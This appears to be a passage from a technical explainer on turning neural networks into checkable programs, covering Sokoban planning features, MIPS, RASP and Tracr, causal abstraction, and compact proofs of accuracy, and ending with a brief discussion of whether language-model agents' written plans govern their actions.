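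The six steps can't be run as a program in place of the network, because they leave out what determines when it switches from one box to another. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can also change the plan for no known reason. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their result as partial. It consists of labels, averaged weights and case studies, so we can't compute its fidelity or prove a box formula about it.

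The analysis gives meaning to parts of the memory, which is needed to write a loop invariant for a recurrent policy. A candidate invariant is "if the *right* channel is high at a box's square, the next push there goes right". But an invariant must always hold, and changing the box channels changed the next action as intended in only 86% of cases. The main features also appeared in four other networks of the same design, so they are unlikely to be specific to one training run. Other designs may learn a different algorithm.

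### Recovering a program automatically

For much smaller recurrent networks, a computer can do the whole job. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, developed a method called MIPS that turns a network into a Python program:

1. Train recurrent networks of various sizes on a task, and look for the smallest that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes. For example, doubling a hidden value and halving the weights that use it makes no difference to the output, so one can choose whichever version has simpler numbers. Weights within 0.01 of a whole number are rounded at the end.
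3. Record the hidden states and translate them into bits or whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all have the form 1.5·k + 0.2, so they stand for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Make a table of how these bits or numbers change with each input, and search for a short formula that reproduces it.
5. Put the formulas into a loop over the inputs.

The first three steps resemble extracting an automaton from hidden states. MIPS adds formulas, which can replace long tables of transitions.

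One of the networks adds two binary numbers, starting with the last digits. Its hidden states form four clusters, which stand for two bits, the output digit and the carry. There are 24 ways to assign the two bits to four clusters, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program:

    digit := 1 if an odd number of (carry, first, second) are 1, else 0
    carry := 1 if at least two of (carry, first, second) are 1, else 0

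Both lines use the old carry. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1), the program outputs 0 and carries 1, outputs 0 and carries 1, then outputs 1. The last output is the leftmost digit, so the result is 100, or 4. This is the method children learn at school, and nobody gave it to the network.

Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program extracted from the network correctly adds any two binary numbers. The network has only passed tests. Small errors in its hidden state could build up on very long numbers, while the program's bits stay exact.

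MIPS was tested on 62 tasks, most of them simple operations on lists of numbers, and solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The test included only tasks that a small recurrent network had learned perfectly, so the success rate on arbitrary tasks would be lower.

In some cases, noise in the hidden state caused just a few wrong entries in the table, but these were enough to prevent MIPS from finding a formula. Other failures were more fundamental. To find the most frequent number in a list, the networks used continuous values that don't form clusters, so the translation into whole numbers failed. The search also grows quickly, from 40,320 possible assignments for three bits to about 21 trillion for four.

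### Programs for transformers

A transformer processes all positions of a sequence in parallel, with no hidden state passed from one input to the next. Its main operation, attention, computes a weighted average of values from other positions. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language based on this design. Two RASP operations together correspond to attention. The first, *select*, determines which positions each position uses, and the second, *aggregate*, averages the values found there. All other operations work on each position separately, as the transformer's other layers do.

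Take the vehicle from the previous section that stops at the second alarm. In RASP style, its program is:

    before := select all positions up to this one
    share := aggregate(before, 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise)
    if share · position ≥ 2 then stop
    else drive

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | clear | alarm | clear | alarm |
| Share of alarms so far | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
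| Share · position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Action | drive | drive | drive | stop |

An automaton needs about a hundred states to stop at the hundredth alarm, while this program needs only a different constant. No finite automaton can compare two counts of any size, as the robot in the tunnel must, but a similar program with exact arithmetic can.

The Tracr compiler translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can use the resulting transformers to test interpretability methods, because they know which algorithm each one implements. But compiled transformers are unusual in that their attention either selects a position fully or ignores it, and according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they often have more layers than they need.

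*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) instead uses transformers with a restricted design, in which attention is all-or-nothing and each variable takes one of a fixed set of values. After ordinary training by gradient descent, a fixed procedure converts the network into Python. The conversion involves no guessing, so a proof about the program also holds for the network. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) cites a verifier that translates such programs into logical formulas for Z3, a general-purpose solver. This approach requires choosing the restricted design before training.

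*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a newer method that works on small transformers trained in the ordinary way. The method first rewrites the network as an equivalent program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose attention is a weighted average, as in a normal transformer. This program can be exponentially long. The method then uses interventions to find parts it can remove, and simplifies the rest.

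This works for transformers that still perform well on sequences longer than those in training, but fails for others. The paper rejects looking for a program that matches one of these others only on the training lengths, because the program would not match the network on longer sequences and so could not help explain why the network fails there.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) gives a possible reason for the difference. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested on up to 150 were almost perfect at finding the majority symbol, a task that a counting version of RASP can express. Their accuracy was low at every length on parity (deciding whether a count is odd or even), which this version of RASP cannot express. MIPS, by contrast, recovered a program for parity from a recurrent network but failed on majority. The kind of program one can extract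 therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the task.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers need a precise test of whether a network really carries out a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a theory of this for mechanistic interpretability. An alignment matches each variable of the algorithm with a group of activations and gives a function that translates the activations' values into a value of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment if the following is true for every input and every change to the matched activations:

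If we change the network's activations, run the network and translate the result, we get the same values as when we translate the change, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm.

With no change, this is exact equivalence. The other cases add a claim about what happens in between.

Suppose a delivery robot has two stops left and has to recharge first if the trip is longer than its range:

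    trip := leg1 + leg2
    if trip > range then recharge
    else go

Two networks choose exactly the same actions as this program:

| | First hidden value | Second hidden value | Recharges if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | leg1 + leg2 | range | first > second |
| Network B | leg1 | range − leg2 | first > second |

An *interchange intervention* can tell them apart. It copies activations from one run into another, here to test whether the first hidden value is the variable *trip*:

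1. Choose a base input, with legs of 2 and 3 and a range of 8. The trip is 5, so the robot goes.
2. Choose a source input, with legs of 4 and 6 and a range of 12. The trip is 10, and the robot goes here too.
3. Run the network on the base input again, but replace its first hidden value with the one from the source input.
4. Make the same change in the program. With a trip of 10 and a range of 8, it recharges.

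Network A compares 10 with 8 and recharges, as predicted. Network B compares 4 with 5 and goes, so its first hidden value is not *trip*. No other alignment with B's hidden values works either, because different values of *trip* can produce the same hidden values. For example, if leg1 is 2, a second leg of 3 with a range of 8 gives the same two hidden values as a second leg of 4 with a range of 9.

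Researchers usually report the share of such interventions in which the network does what the algorithm predicts. Like fidelity, this share is measured on a sample, so even 100% does not prove that the definition is satisfied.

### The objection that any algorithm fits

The function that translates the activations can compute part of the algorithm itself. Suppose the first layer of a third network only copies leg1, leg2 and range. That layer doesn't add the legs, but we can still "find" the trip in its activations by translating the three copies into the numbers leg1 + leg2, leg2 and range. For the base input, these are 5, 3 and 8. The intervention changes the 5 to 10. Translating back gives legs of 7 and 3, so the rest of the network recharges, as the program predicts.

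*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated. The paper's experiments reached nearly perfect agreement even with models that could not do the task. An interchange test with an unrestricted translation therefore gives no evidence about what the network computes.

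The usual answer is to allow only linear translations. This assumes that networks represent information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition does not include this assumption. A linear translation may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, but they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The restriction also does not fully prevent the problem, since the translation in the copying example was linear.

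A stricter answer is to use translations that compute almost nothing. The Sokoban result is strong in this respect, because a translation that only reads one channel at one square cannot find the path itself. However, there may be few networks that store their plans in a form this easy to read. Another possibility is to allow complicated explanations but penalize their complexity, and compact proofs offer a way to do this.

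### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation of a network into a proof of a lower bound on its accuracy. They judge the proof by how close the bound is to the real accuracy and how much computation is needed to check the proof. An explanation that requires a complicated translation doesn't help if checking the translation takes more computation than the explanation saves.

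"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, finding the exact accuracy by trying every input means testing about 16.8 million inputs. If somebody finds that the attention goes mostly to the largest number and that the network outputs whichever number receives the most attention, a proof can use this. In outline, it checks for each pair of numbers that the larger one receives much more attention, and for each number that attention to it leads to the right output. This takes thousands of checks instead of millions.

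The shorter proof usually gives a weaker lower bound on accuracy, because it has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 small effects can each shift the output by up to 0.01. If they are random, they largely cancel and shift it by about 0.1. The proof can't rely on this cancellation, so it has to allow for a shift of 1. Gross and colleagues call these unexplained effects structureless errors and identify their accumulation as a key obstacle.

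They found that more understanding made shorter proofs possible, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. However, they could not much shorten the part of the proof about how attention to a number leads to the output. Their networks had only one layer, and the proofs did not lead to any fundamentally new insight into them.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later extended the method to networks trained on a harder task, combining two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Its new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations of the same networks, which is good evidence that it describes them better.

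*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines the layers that process each position separately, which Gross and colleagues had left out. For such a layer with 65,536 weights and 10,000 inputs, trying every input takes about 655 million operations. The paper aims for proofs that take roughly as many operations as the number of weights plus the number of inputs, here about 76,000.

People still write these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) names this as the main bottleneck for larger models.

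A compact proof is about the network itself, so its result doesn't have to be transferred from an extracted program. But a bound on accuracy can't establish a box formula, because accuracy is an average and the proof would have to cover every state in the invariant, as VerSAILLE's check does. If its leftover errors are small enough, an explanation might also reduce the computation needed for that check.

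### Plans written in text

An agent built on a language model often writes down a plan before it acts, but extraction is still needed because the network chooses the actions, whereas in the 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues a running program does. The plan becomes part of the network's next input, so in the notation (a, h) := g(x, h) it belongs to the memory h, while the policy is still g. If the plan is "report the alarm, then move", the network may still output "move" first. One can test the plan's influence by editing it and checking whether the actions change accordingly, much as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player's activations. If they do, this is evidence only about the tested cases. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern agents that appear to reason also pursue a goal internally.
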